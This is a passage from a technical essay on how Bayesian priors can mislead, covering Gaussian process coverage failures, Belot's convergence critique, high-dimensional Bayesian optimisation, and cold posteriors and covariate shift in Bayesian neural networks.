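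This answer works in the two-rate example. The recorded outcomes favour separate success rates for the two kinds of group over a common rate by more than 10³⁰ to one, so an analyst who had given a relationship a prior probability of one in a billion would end up almost certain of it. But the analyst must have included the possibility in advance. The opposing commenter similarly argued that the result came from the choice of prior, before any updating.

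Bayesian inference is guaranteed to perform at least as well as any other method if the data were generated from the prior. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues more broadly that this assumption very rarely holds and that its consequences are hard to see, as with the million uniform priors.

Steinhardt also questions two theorems that Bayesians cite in support of their view. The Dutch book argument is that someone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. The complete class theorem is, roughly, that for every non-Bayesian method some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt replies that neither helps an analyst find a good prior. The analyst with a million independent uniform priors is safe from Dutch books, but the resulting posterior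 is useless when the true average is 0.8. Even so, no method beats that posterior in every world, because it is almost perfect when the average is 0.5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had popularised Bayesian reasoning on the forum, replied in the comments on Steinhardt's essay that Bayesianism is a "coherent background epistemology" and not a toolbox of algorithms. He thought people should use whatever method works, and that when a frequentist method works there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. To change his mind, a critic would have to show that the Bayesian rules give wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. Steinhardt answered that many methods satisfying the theorems are terrible, and that a theory of knowledge should help people choose among them.

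The Robins–Ritov example does not meet Yudkowsky's test. A well-calibrated prior would reflect how often observation chances and outcomes go together in studies of this kind, and its posterior would correct for selection. When the two are unrelated, the shared-mean posterior is legitimate and more accurate than weighting. But this defence assumes a well-calibrated prior, which the analyst in the example lacked. The uniform prior looked reasonable for each group but was far too confident about the average. The shared-mean prior corrected that but was just as overconfident about the correlation between outcomes and observation chances. Another commenter on "The trouble with Bayes" was losing faith in the Bayesian ideal for a related reason, the lack of progress in explaining what an ideal prior represents and how to construct one.

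## An unknown curve with a Gaussian process prior

In the survey with a million groups, nothing indicated which groups were similar, so an outcome in one group was informative about the others only through a shared mean. An unknown curve, such as a patient's response to every possible dose of a drug, also involves far more unknowns than measurements. But neighbouring doses usually have similar effects, and a prior can express this. The standard choice is a Gaussian process, under which the curve's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The correlation between two values usually falls as the points move apart, and how it falls determines how smooth the curve is likely to be under the prior.

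### A curve as a list of coefficients

We can write a curve on an interval as a sum of fixed waves of rising frequency, with coefficients β₁, β₂, and so on. For a suitable set of waves, a Gaussian process prior with mean zero is the same as an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero on each coefficient, with variances that fall towards zero as the frequency rises. *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (Freedman, 1999) works out two cases. For Brownian motion, a jagged random path, the variance of βᵢ falls like 1/i². Integrating that path once gives a much smoother curve, for which the variance falls like 1/i⁴.

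Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, study a general version. In its simplest form, known as the sequence model, the data and the prior are

Xᵢ ~ N(βᵢ, 1/n), βᵢ ~ N(0, i^(−1−2α)), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here n plays the part of the sample size, and α sets the assumed smoothness. Brownian motion corresponds to α = 1/2 and its integral to α = 3/2. The Gaussian update applies to each coefficient separately:

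posterior mean = nXᵢ/(n + i^(1+2α)), posterior variance = 1/(n + i^(1+2α)).

The data dominate the estimate at frequencies below about i = n^(1/(1+2α)), and the prior dominates above that. The error of an estimated curve is the square root of the summed squared errors in its coefficients, which equals the root mean square gap between the estimated and true curves.

### A prior that is too smooth

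Suppose n = 10,000 and the true coefficients are βᵢ = 1/i. The analyst expects a smooth curve and chooses α = 2, so the prior variances are i^(−5). The root mean square error of the posterior mean is 0.37, but the root mean square spread of the posterior is only 0.025. The 95% credible ball, centered at the posterior mean and holding 95% of the posterior probability, has a radius of about 0.035. The true curve is roughly ten times that far from the posterior mean, so the ball practically never contains it.

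| Coefficients | Expected squared error | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.0033 | 0.00046 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.0840 | 0.00016 |
| Above 20 | 0.0487 | 0.000001 |
| All | 0.1360 | 0.00062 |

Most of the damage comes from coefficients that the data measure well. The tenth coefficient is 0.1, and its measurement has a standard deviation of 0.01. But its prior standard deviation is only 0.003, so the posterior is about 0.009 ± 0.003, and the true value is 30 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. Beyond the twentieth coefficient, the posterior is nearly the same as the prior, so it concentrates the remaining coefficients tightly around zero.

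More data make the overconfidence worse, because with α = 2 the error shrinks like n^(−1/10) while the spread shrinks faster, like n^(−2/5). If the analyst had chosen α = 1/2, the prior variances would have been 1/i², equal to the squares of the true coefficients, and the error and the spread would have agreed.

| n | Error, α = 2 | Spread, α = 2 | Error and spread, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
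| 1,000,000 | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.013 |

Freedman points out that most of the difficulties with such priors already appear with only the first √n coefficients, so having infinitely many is not the cause. Here that would be 100 unknowns and a sample size of 10,000, which many analysts would consider plenty of data.

### Coverage under rougher and smoother priors

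Knapik and colleagues proved a general result about this mismatch. They define a curve as having smoothness s if the sum of i^(2s)βᵢ² is finite. The coefficients 1/i satisfy this for every s below 1/2, so the analyst in the example assumed far too much smoothness. For a prior with a fixed scale, the coverage of credible balls behaves as follows as n grows:

- If α is below s, coverage tends to 1, uniformly over curves whose sum is at most 1.
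- If α equals s, coverage tends to 1 for each fixed curve. But if the true curve may change with n, there are sequences of curves, with sums that stay bounded, along which coverage tends to any chosen value below 1.
- If α is above s, there are curves for which coverage tends to 0, and a single fixed curve can have this property.

A prior that is too smooth fails for some curves but not all, because a set of rough curves defined in this way also includes very smooth ones.

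A prior that is too rough is safer but less accurate. Suppose the true coefficients are 1/i² and the analyst uses α = 1/2, again with n = 10,000. The posterior's spread is 0.125 and the actual error is 0.088. With α = 3/2, which matches these coefficients, the error would be only 0.033. The rough prior's 95% ball is only moderately too large, but it contains the true curve almost every time, because nearly all posterior draws lie about 0.125 from the posterior mean and the true curve is almost always about 0.088 from it. Knapik and colleagues conclude that a prior slightly rougher than the truth may be the best choice, because it loses little accuracy and still gives a reasonable idea of the uncertainty.

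*Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) finds the same pattern when the analyst observes the curve only indirectly, and describes the coverage under overly smooth priors as "disastrous".

An analyst can also correct a prior that is too smooth by making it wider. Knapik and colleagues show that the right multiplier can give a smooth prior the best possible rate of convergence for a rougher curve, but that no multiplier can do this for a prior that is much too rough. In the first example, with α = 2 and true coefficients 1/i, multiplying every prior variance by a constant has the following effect.

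| Multiplier on the prior variances | Error | Spread | Coverage of the 95% ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.025 | practically 0% |
| 10⁶ | 0.131 | 0.103 | below 0.1% |
| 10⁷ | 0.137 | 0.130 | about 67% |
| 10⁸ | 0.158 | 0.164 | about 99.8% |

The most accurate of these priors still gives almost no coverage. Multiplying its variances by 100 raises the error by a fifth and the coverage to nearly 100%, so an analyst who wants reliable uncertainty estimates should choose a wider prior than the most accurate one.

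The best smoothness for the prior also depends on what is being estimated. According to Knapik and colleagues, α = s is best for the whole curve, but α = s − 1/2 is best for its value at one point. Similarly, no single prior worked for every weighted sum of pixels. The problem is milder for summaries that average over the curve smoothly enough, because their credible intervals have the nominal coverage in large samples if the prior isn't too smooth. Baek and Papagiannouli (2024), in *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, extend part of this to nonlinear problems, such as inferring how easily fluid flows through underground rock. They show that intervals for linear summaries have at least the nominal coverage, under conditions on the smoothness of the unknown and on how the prior fits the likelihood.

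### Curves that come from the prior

The results so far should not trouble a Bayesian whose prior is right, because a draw from the prior has smoothness just below α and the average coverage over such draws is exactly 95%. But two well-known papers show that this average hides failures for individual curves.

Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, considers noisy measurements of a smooth function at n evenly spaced points, with a Gaussian process prior related to integrated Brownian motion. Coverage tends to exceed its nominal level. But for almost every function drawn from the prior, coverage falls below any given positive number at infinitely many sample sizes. Knapik and colleagues summarise this as zero coverage for almost every function, which is stronger than what Cox proved, because coverage that keeps returning to values near zero need not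 stay there.

Freedman derived a similar result for the sequence model, where the calculations are simpler. The result concerns the squared distance between the true curve and the posterior mean. The Bayesian distribution of this distance comes from varying the curve with the data fixed, while the frequentist distribution comes from varying the data with the curve fixed. Freedman shows that, for almost all curves under the prior, the frequentist distribution is narrower, because part of the Bayesian variation becomes bias once the curve is fixed. The centre of the frequentist distribution also moves back and forth as n grows, eventually going arbitrarily far in both directions relative to the width of the Bayesian distribution.

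With α = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the squared distance has a posterior standard deviation of 0.00125. The bias shifts its centre by an amount that has a standard deviation of 0.00044 across curves. About 62% of curves drawn from the prior have coverage of at least 95%. A curve whose shift is two standard deviations above average has coverage of about 84%.

For coverage to fall to 50%, the shift would have to be almost five standard deviations. An earlier version of Cox's paper, Cox (1986), *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression*, shows that the largest shifts grow only like the square root of log log n, so a typical curve would reach 50% coverage only at a sample size with thousands of digits. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it has little practical effect for an analyst with the right prior. The same report explains that the guarantee fails because there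 are infinitely many unknowns. With finitely many, the bias becomes negligible compared with the random error as data accumulate, but with infinitely many, new coefficients keep reaching the changeover between data and prior, so the bias and the random error remain of the same order.

The failure depends on how fast the prior variances fall. Freedman proves that if they fall exponentially, the Bayesian and frequentist distributions of the squared distance merge in probability for curves drawn from the prior.

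In these theorems, "almost all" means a set of curves with prior probability 1. Freedman also considers a topological meaning of "most", under which the error behaves very differently. A set is nowhere dense if every ball, however small, contains a smaller ball that misses the set. A countable union of such sets is called meagre and counts as small. A property is typical if it holds outside some meagre set. With α = 1/2, almost all curves under the prior have a mean squared error close to π/(2√n). For topologically typical curves, the error falls to half of this along some sequences of sample sizes, but along others it converges to zero more slowly than any rate chosen in advance.

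### Why a change of scale separates two priors completely

Two priors with slightly different scales overlap less and less as unknowns are added, and with infinitely many unknowns they do not overlap at all. Suppose the coefficients βᵢ have variances 1/i² under one prior and standard deviations 5% larger under the other, so that the second prior's variances are 1.1025/i². By the law of large numbers, as N grows, the average of i²βᵢ² over the first N coefficients tends to 1 with probability 1 under the first prior, and to 1.1025 with probability 1 under the second. The set of curves for which this average tends to 1 therefore has probability 1 under the first prior and 0 under the second, which makes the two priors mutually singular.

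By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, two Gaussian distributions are either mutually singular or give probability zero to exactly the same events. For independent coefficients with mean zero and positive variances, the second case holds if and only if the sum of (rᵢ − 1)² is finite, where rᵢ is the ratio of coefficient i's variances under the two distributions. Changing finitely many variances keeps the sum finite, but multiplying all of them by a constant other than 1 makes it infinite.

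The disagreement remains after both analysts see the data, whatever the sample size. Knapik and colleagues prove that the posterior in this model gives probability zero to the same events as the prior, so the two posteriors are also mutually singular. Yet the two posteriors give nearly the same estimates. With n = 10,000, the posterior spread is 0.125 under the first prior and 0.128 under the second. The analysts contradict each other only about the infinitely fine detail of the curve, which neither can observe. Singularity alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the choice of prior affects a practical conclusion.

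### Learning the smoothness from the data

A careful analyst would not keep α = 2 in the first example, because under that prior the measurement of the tenth coefficient should be within about 0.02 of zero, but it will be near 0.1. Most analysts would learn α from the data, for example by empirical Bayes, which chooses the α that makes the data most probable. With true coefficients 1/i and n = 10,000, this gives an α of 0.50, give or take 0.02, and the posterior's spread then matches its error.

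Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, proved that this method nonetheless fails for some curves, which they call "inconvenient truths". The curves they construct have long runs of zero coefficients. When the changeover between data and prior lies near the end of such a run, the curve looks smoother than it is, so the method chooses too large an α.

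As a numerical example, let βᵢ = 1/i for i ≤ 4 and i ≥ 100, with βᵢ = 0 in between. A slow trend with a faint, rapid vibration on top would have coefficients of this kind. With n = 10,000, the method typically gives α of about 1.25. The posterior's spread is 0.04, but the actual error is about 0.11, nearly all of it from the coefficients after the gap. The 95% credible ball has a radius of about 0.05 and almost never contains the true curve.

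The data in this example do contain some evidence of the missing signal. The sum of squares of measurements 100 to 199 would be about 3.6 standard deviations above its expected value under noise alone. But a single α has to describe every frequency, and the 95 empty coefficients have more influence on its value. An analyst who suspected a vibration could look for it directly.

Szabó and colleagues also proved that learned smoothness works for a large class of curves. A curve has a polished tail if, for some constants L and ρ and every N beyond some point,

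βN² + βN+1² + … ≤ L (βN² + … + β²ρN).

Here N, N+1 and ρN are positions in the list of coefficients. The condition requires the energy in one band of frequencies to be a reasonable share of all the energy at higher frequencies, which rules out long gaps followed by a strong signal. If the analyst enlarges the credible balls by a suitable constant factor, their coverage tends to 1 for all polished-tail curves with the same constants, and the balls still shrink at close to the best possible rate. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) uses a more general version of the condition to extend such results to other priors.

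Szabó and colleagues give three reasons to think that few curves violate the condition. First, excluding the curves that do makes worst-case estimation barely easier. Second, in a topology that takes smoothness into account, the curves that violate a slightly stricter condition form a nowhere dense set. Third, every prior in the family gives probability 1 to curves with polished tails, so anyone who believes one of these priors already accepts the condition. The third reason will persuade only people who trust the prior, and the second depends on the choice of topology. In the ordinary distance between curves, every curve in the model has both well-behaved and deceptive curves arbitrarily close to it.

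No other method avoids this problem. Szabó and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Low, which shows that confidence sets generally cannot have good coverage for curves of every smoothness while also being as small as possible for the smooth ones. Any statement about the unobserved high frequencies requires an assumption, and polished tails are a fairly weak one.

### Certainty of reaching the truth

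Another defence relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Under mild conditions, if unlimited data would determine the truth, the posterior converges to it for every possible truth outside a set of prior probability zero. This is because the posterior probability of any statement about the unknown is the analyst's expectation, given the data so far, of a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If unlimited data would settle the statement, these expectations converge to the quantity's actual value with probability 1 under the analyst's own joint distribution for the unknown and the data. Before seeing any data, the analyst therefore assigns probability 1 to the posterior converging to the truth.

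The philosopher Gordon Belot regards this certainty as a defect. His *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" means pride) argues that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory, because it requires certainty of success even at tasks where failure is the typical outcome. The certainty is harmless for a coin or a die, because any prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible truth leads to convergence. But for a chance process with infinitely many possible outcomes, Freedman's results from the 1960s, which Belot cites, show that topologically typical priors lead to convergence only for a meagre set of truths. Some priors do lead to convergence for every truth, but they are exceptional.

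In Belot's main example, an agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones one digit at a time and has to judge whether it is eventually periodic, meaning that from some point on it repeats a fixed block forever. Any finite string of digits is compatible with both answers. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to the digits being tosses of a fair coin and divides the other half among a list of the eventually periodic sequences. The first on the list, all zeros, gets nine tenths of that half, the next gets nine hundredths, and so on. After ten zeros, the probability that the sequence is eventually periodic is about 99.9%. Someone can then bring that probability below 1/2 with at most five more digits, by choosing them to contradict whichever periodic sequence is most probable.

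The sequence can then follow some periodic pattern until the probability rises above 1/2 again, and this switching can continue forever. Belot shows that the same can happen with any open-minded prior, meaning one for which, after any data, some further digits would bring the probability to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2. The sequences that cause endless switching are topologically typical, but they have probability zero under the prior.

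The critics attack different steps of the argument. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, rejects countable additivity, which the convergence theorems assume. Under this assumption, the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians require only finite additivity, which allows, for example, a uniform distribution over all the whole numbers. Elga points out that these Bayesians can rationally be uncertain whether they will converge to the truth. This answers the charge against Bayesianism in general, but it does little to help a statistician with a Gaussian prior, which is countably additive.

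*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) argues that the topological standard would require extreme prior opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. This objection is strong because, in a topologically typical sequence of zeros and ones, the running proportion of ones keeps returning close to both 0 and 1. Someone who treated typical sequences as the probable ones would have to be certain that the frequency of ones in the data would never stabilise. Belot acknowledges that, in the spaces at issue, every probability distribution gives probability zero to some topologically typical set, so the two standards must conflict.

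*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that most of Belot's worries disappear if we interpret convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is topologically typical for several natural classes of questions, but that every sufficiently complex class includes some questions for which success is atypical.

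For an analyst fitting a curve, it matters more that Doob's theorem covers only truths that the prior treats as possible. The prior with α = 2 gives probability zero to all curves as rough as the one with coefficients 1/i. Freedman proved that in the sequence model the posterior mean still converges to every curve whose squared coefficients have a finite sum. But his result concerns only the limit, and in this example the mean converges very slowly and the posterior's spread is far too small at every stage.

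### Optimising a function of many inputs

Bayesian optimisation shows how much a better Gaussian process prior can help. The method looks for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the yield of a chemical process at given settings. The analyst puts a Gaussian process prior on the function, evaluates it at a few inputs, and uses the posterior to choose the next one, often the one with the largest expected improvement over the best value so far. For years, researchers thought the method worked poorly for functions of many input variables, and they developed special algorithms that assumed, for example, that only a few of the variables matter.

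The difficulty comes largely from the length scale ℓ, which determines how quickly the correlation between two function values falls with distance. A common choice for the correlation at distance r is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). If each of D inputs ranges from 0 to 1, two random points have an average squared distance of D/6. The table gives the correlation at that distance for a fixed length scale and for one that grows with the square root of D.

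| Inputs | Correlation, ℓ = 0.5 | Correlation, ℓ = 0.5√D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.72 |

With 100 inputs and the fixed length scale, an evaluation is informative only about points close to it. Almost everywhere else the posterior is the same as the prior, as it was for the groups that nobody sampled, so the method has no basis for choosing where to evaluate next. Using a length scale that seems moderate for one input therefore means assuming an extremely complicated function of 100 inputs.

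Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, kept the standard method but scaled the prior on the length scale with the square root of the number of inputs. The method then clearly outperformed the best specialised algorithms on several real-world problems with many inputs. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for such problems, describes this prior as arguably the simplest solution so far and notes that the rest of the algorithm is almost identical to the one from the 1970s, when the field began. It also quotes Jonas Mockus, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1974 that finding suitable priors for different classes of functions was "probably the most important problem" in the Bayesian approach to optimisation.

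Analysts usually fit the length scale to the data instead of fixing it, but fitting often fails to correct a length scale that is too short. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains why. The usual software starts from an initial length scale and adjusts it step by step to make the data more probable. If the initial value is so short that all the evaluated points are practically uncorrelated, a small change barely affects that probability, so the length scale hardly moves. In one case, 500 steps would have changed it by at most 0.00006.

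The paper also fitted length scales to random functions of 1,000 inputs with a true length scale of 0.5. Maximum likelihood left the length scale where it started. With a prior on the length scale and ten observations, the estimate first moved towards the prior's peak and then settled between the peak and the true value. The prior therefore helps both by favouring simpler functions and by moving the length scale from its starting value when the data alone would not.

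The longer length scale is still an assumption, and it could be too long for a function that changes rapidly with many of its inputs. Such errors matter less in optimisation, because the analyst needs only a good input and can check its value by evaluating the function there. Good optimisation results are therefore not evidence that the posterior's credible intervals have the right coverage.

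## Neural networks with Gaussian priors on their weights

A Gaussian process prior describes an unknown function directly. With a neural network, the analyst usually puts the prior on the weights instead, and then has to work out what it implies about the function.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In image classification, the last layer gives each class a score, and the network converts the scores to probabilities. Standard training looks for one set of weights that fits the training labels, usually with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalised fit is the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. A Bayesian neural network uses the whole posterior. It typically gives every weight an independent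 N(0, α²) prior and averages the predictions over the posterior for the weights w:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

### What a prior on weights implies about the function

Suppose a network has 100 ReLU units in each hidden layer, an N(0, 1) prior on every weight, and one output score z. The first of two classes has probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A ReLU halves the mean square of its input, and the next weighted sum adds 100 such terms, so each hidden layer multiplies the mean square of the score by 50.

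Now take two inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other. In a wide network, if a unit's weighted sums for the two inputs have correlation ρ across draws from the prior, the correlation one layer later is about

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

| Hidden layers | Typical size of the score | Correlation between the two scores | Probability that both inputs get the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
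| 1 | 7 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 3 | 350 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 10 | 300,000,000 | 0.87 | 84% |

A score of 7 already means a probability of 99.9%. A ten-layer network drawn from the prior therefore almost certainly classifies nearly every input with complete confidence, and probably puts unrelated inputs in the same class. Reducing the prior variance to 2/100 keeps the scores moderate but does not change the correlations, which do not depend on the variance.

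Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found a similar pattern in ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. They drew weights from the N(0, 1) prior and ran the network with each draw on the training images of CIFAR-10, which are small colour photographs in ten classes. With a typical draw, the network assigned most of the probability to the same few classes for every image. The predictions were close to uniform when averaged over many draws, so the prior would have seemed neutral to an analyst who looked only at the average.

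### Predictions that improve when the posterior is too narrow

A prior like this might do no harm if the data overrule it. Wenzel and colleagues tested the resulting posteriors by adding a temperature T:

p_T(w | data) ∝ [p(data | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. At T = 0.1, each observation counts ten times and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its variance. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at its peak. A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior. It gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does, the opposite of a learning rate below 1.

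In the Gaussian update, cooling multiplies the posterior variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. A neural network is not linear in its weights, so cooling changes its average predictions too. If the prior and likelihood are right, no other temperature gives better probabilities on average than T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this with small networks on data generated from the prior.

With real data, T = 1 gave poor predictions. ResNet-20 classified about 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly at T = 1, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the standard way. Accuracy rose clearly once T was below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions were better than those of the single network. For a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, T worked best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering T also improved calibration, meaning that the predicted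 probabilities matched the actual frequencies better.

Earlier researchers had used low temperatures, usually without drawing attention to it. In one case, Wenzel and colleagues traced the low temperature to a programming mistake.

They then looked for the cause and found no serious error in the sampling method. Changing the number of images per sampling step or the prior variance did not remove the effect. The effect grew with the size of the network, which they took as evidence against the prior, but they did not regard the prior as the only possible cause.

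### Flipped and cropped images

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior much more thoroughly in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle moving over the posterior surface and gives correct samples if it runs long enough. They ran it on 512 Google TPU chips. The CIFAR-10 run produced 720 sampled networks and took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

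At T = 1, their Bayesian average classified 89.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for an average of 50 separately trained networks and 83.4% for a single network. On the film reviews, T = 1 worked best of the temperatures they tried. Both results contradicted the earlier paper.

Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the difference to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues had used it on CIFAR-10, but the HMC study had not. To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without augmentation, using two methods of rescaling the signals inside the network.

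| Rescaling method | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch normalisation | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response normalisation | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped only with data augmentation. One reason could be that the usual calculation averages the log-likelihood over the altered copies of an image, so an image with ten copies still counts as one observation. If the copies were independent observations, the correct calculation would raise this averaged likelihood to the power 10, which is the same as setting T = 0.1 for the likelihood. The copies are near duplicates, so the right exponent is probably lower than 10, but it could still be above 1.

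Augmentation does not explain every case. The film-review network used no augmentation, though Izmailov and colleagues got much better results at T = 1 with the earlier paper's code than that paper reported. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also cites work in which the effect remained after researchers built augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way.

### Labels, priors and underfitting

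In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison proposed another explanation, based on how people build image collections. Suppose three people label each photograph independently, and the collection keeps only photographs on which all three agree. If each person would call a certain blurry photograph a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the probability that all three say "cat" is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that all three say "dog" is 0.3³ = 0.027. Among photographs like this one that are kept, 93% are labeled "cat". The usual likelihood treats each label as one person's opinion, but it represents three matching opinions, so the likelihood should be raised to the power 3.

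This is a real error in the likelihood, but the results in the table are evidence that it isn't the main cause on CIFAR-10. The labels were the same with and without augmentation, and cooling to T = 0.1 made the predictions worse without augmentation, though milder cooling might have helped.

The evidence on the prior is mixed. Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well and that two other prior shapes gave nearly the same accuracy as the Gaussian. They argue that the network's architecture has more influence than the prior on its weights over which functions are probable. They also suggest that a wide prior can be harmless because the individually overconfident networks it favours disagree on difficult images, so their average can still be well calibrated. However, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* reports that priors fitted to data seemed to weaken the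 cold posterior effect in smaller models and strengthen it in larger ones.

Another explanation is that networks drawn from the posterior fit the training data too loosely. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites a paper titled "If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect." Such underfitting can happen with a Gaussian posterior over d weights, where the average of −log(prior × likelihood) over posterior draws exceeds its minimum by dT/2. With 100,000 weights and T = 1, the excess is 50,000 nats. If all of it came from lower likelihood on 50,000 training images, a typical draw would give each correct label about 37% of the probability that the best fit gives it. At T = 0.1, the figure would be 90%.

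Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples fitted the training data less well than a standard network, but the average over those samples was more accurate on new images. Loose fits are therefore not harmful in themselves. If the average also fits too loosely, the cause could be any of the errors already described, such as a prior that is too strong or a likelihood that gives the data too little weight.

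### Approximations to the posterior

Few analysts have the computing power to run HMC on this scale, so most use an approximation, which can itself create a cold posterior effect. A common one is mean-field variational inference, which replaces the posterior with independent Gaussians, one for each weight. Suppose 100 weights have independent N(0, 1) priors, and the data consist of 100 measurements of their sum, each with noise variance 1. The posterior for the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101 and ignores the negative correlations between weights, so the sum has a standard deviation of 0.995, about ten times too large. Cooling to T = 0.01 multiplies the variance by 0.01, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1, the correct value. Here the low temperature corrects an error in the approximation, so the benefit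 of cooling is not evidence against the prior or likelihood.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares several approximations to the posterior on three image datasets. It tests Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, without data augmentation. The choice of approximation mattered much more than the choice of prior, which made little difference even though the priors' tails differed greatly. Mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. The paper recommends choosing the approximation and tuning the temperature on held-out data before spending much effort on simple priors.

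That advice is sensible for users of these approximations, but it does not show that the prior would be unimportant with exact inference. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments, based on compute-intensive sampling, in which priors better suited to the network's architecture improved performance and changed the strength of the effect. They also kept each prior's scale fixed, so their comparison tests the prior's shape more than its width.

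The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies programs that learn to play simplified video games by trial and error and use Bayesian neural networks to decide which actions to explore. Across five temperatures and 50 runs, the programs performed better at lower temperatures. This is surprising because a program that understates its uncertainty should explore too little.

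### Noise on pixels that were always dark

Parts of the posterior that the data don't constrain can also cause wrong predictions. In the HMC study, the Bayesian average lost its advantage when the researchers corrupted the test images, for example by blurring them or adding noise. Its accuracy across all types of corruption was 70.9%, compared with 71.0% for a single network and 77.0% for the 50-network average. For one type, which makes images blocky, its accuracy at the highest intensity was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

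Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which many pixels near the edge are dark in every image. A unit in the first hidden layer computes max(0, b + Σwᵢxᵢ), where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and b is a constant. If pixel i is always dark in training, the following happens:

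1. The weight wᵢ always multiplies zero, so the likelihood is the same for every value of wᵢ.
2. The prior for wᵢ is independent of the other weights, so the posterior for wᵢ is still N(0, α²).
3. If noise lights up the pixel in a test image, each sampled network adds its own random amount, wᵢxᵢ, to the unit's input.
4. A penalised fit maximises the log posterior, in which wᵢ appears only in the term −wᵢ²/(2α²). It therefore sets wᵢ to zero and ignores the noise.

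Izmailov and colleagues used α = 0.1 for MNIST, and their strongest noise had a standard deviation of 3. With 100 dark pixels, the sum of the random amounts would have a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3, which could easily swamp the signal from the digit.

| Test images (MNIST) | Single penalised fit | Mean-field approximation | Bayesian average from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
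| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The cruder approximation did at least as well as the accurate posterior on every corruption shown. Izmailov and colleagues explain that independent Gaussians usually cannot reproduce the prior along directions that combine several weights, so they carry less of the random variation into the predictions. They had suggested in their earlier study that doing well on corrupted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

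The problem extends to any linear pattern that all the training images share. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright in training. Their contribution to a unit's input is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2.

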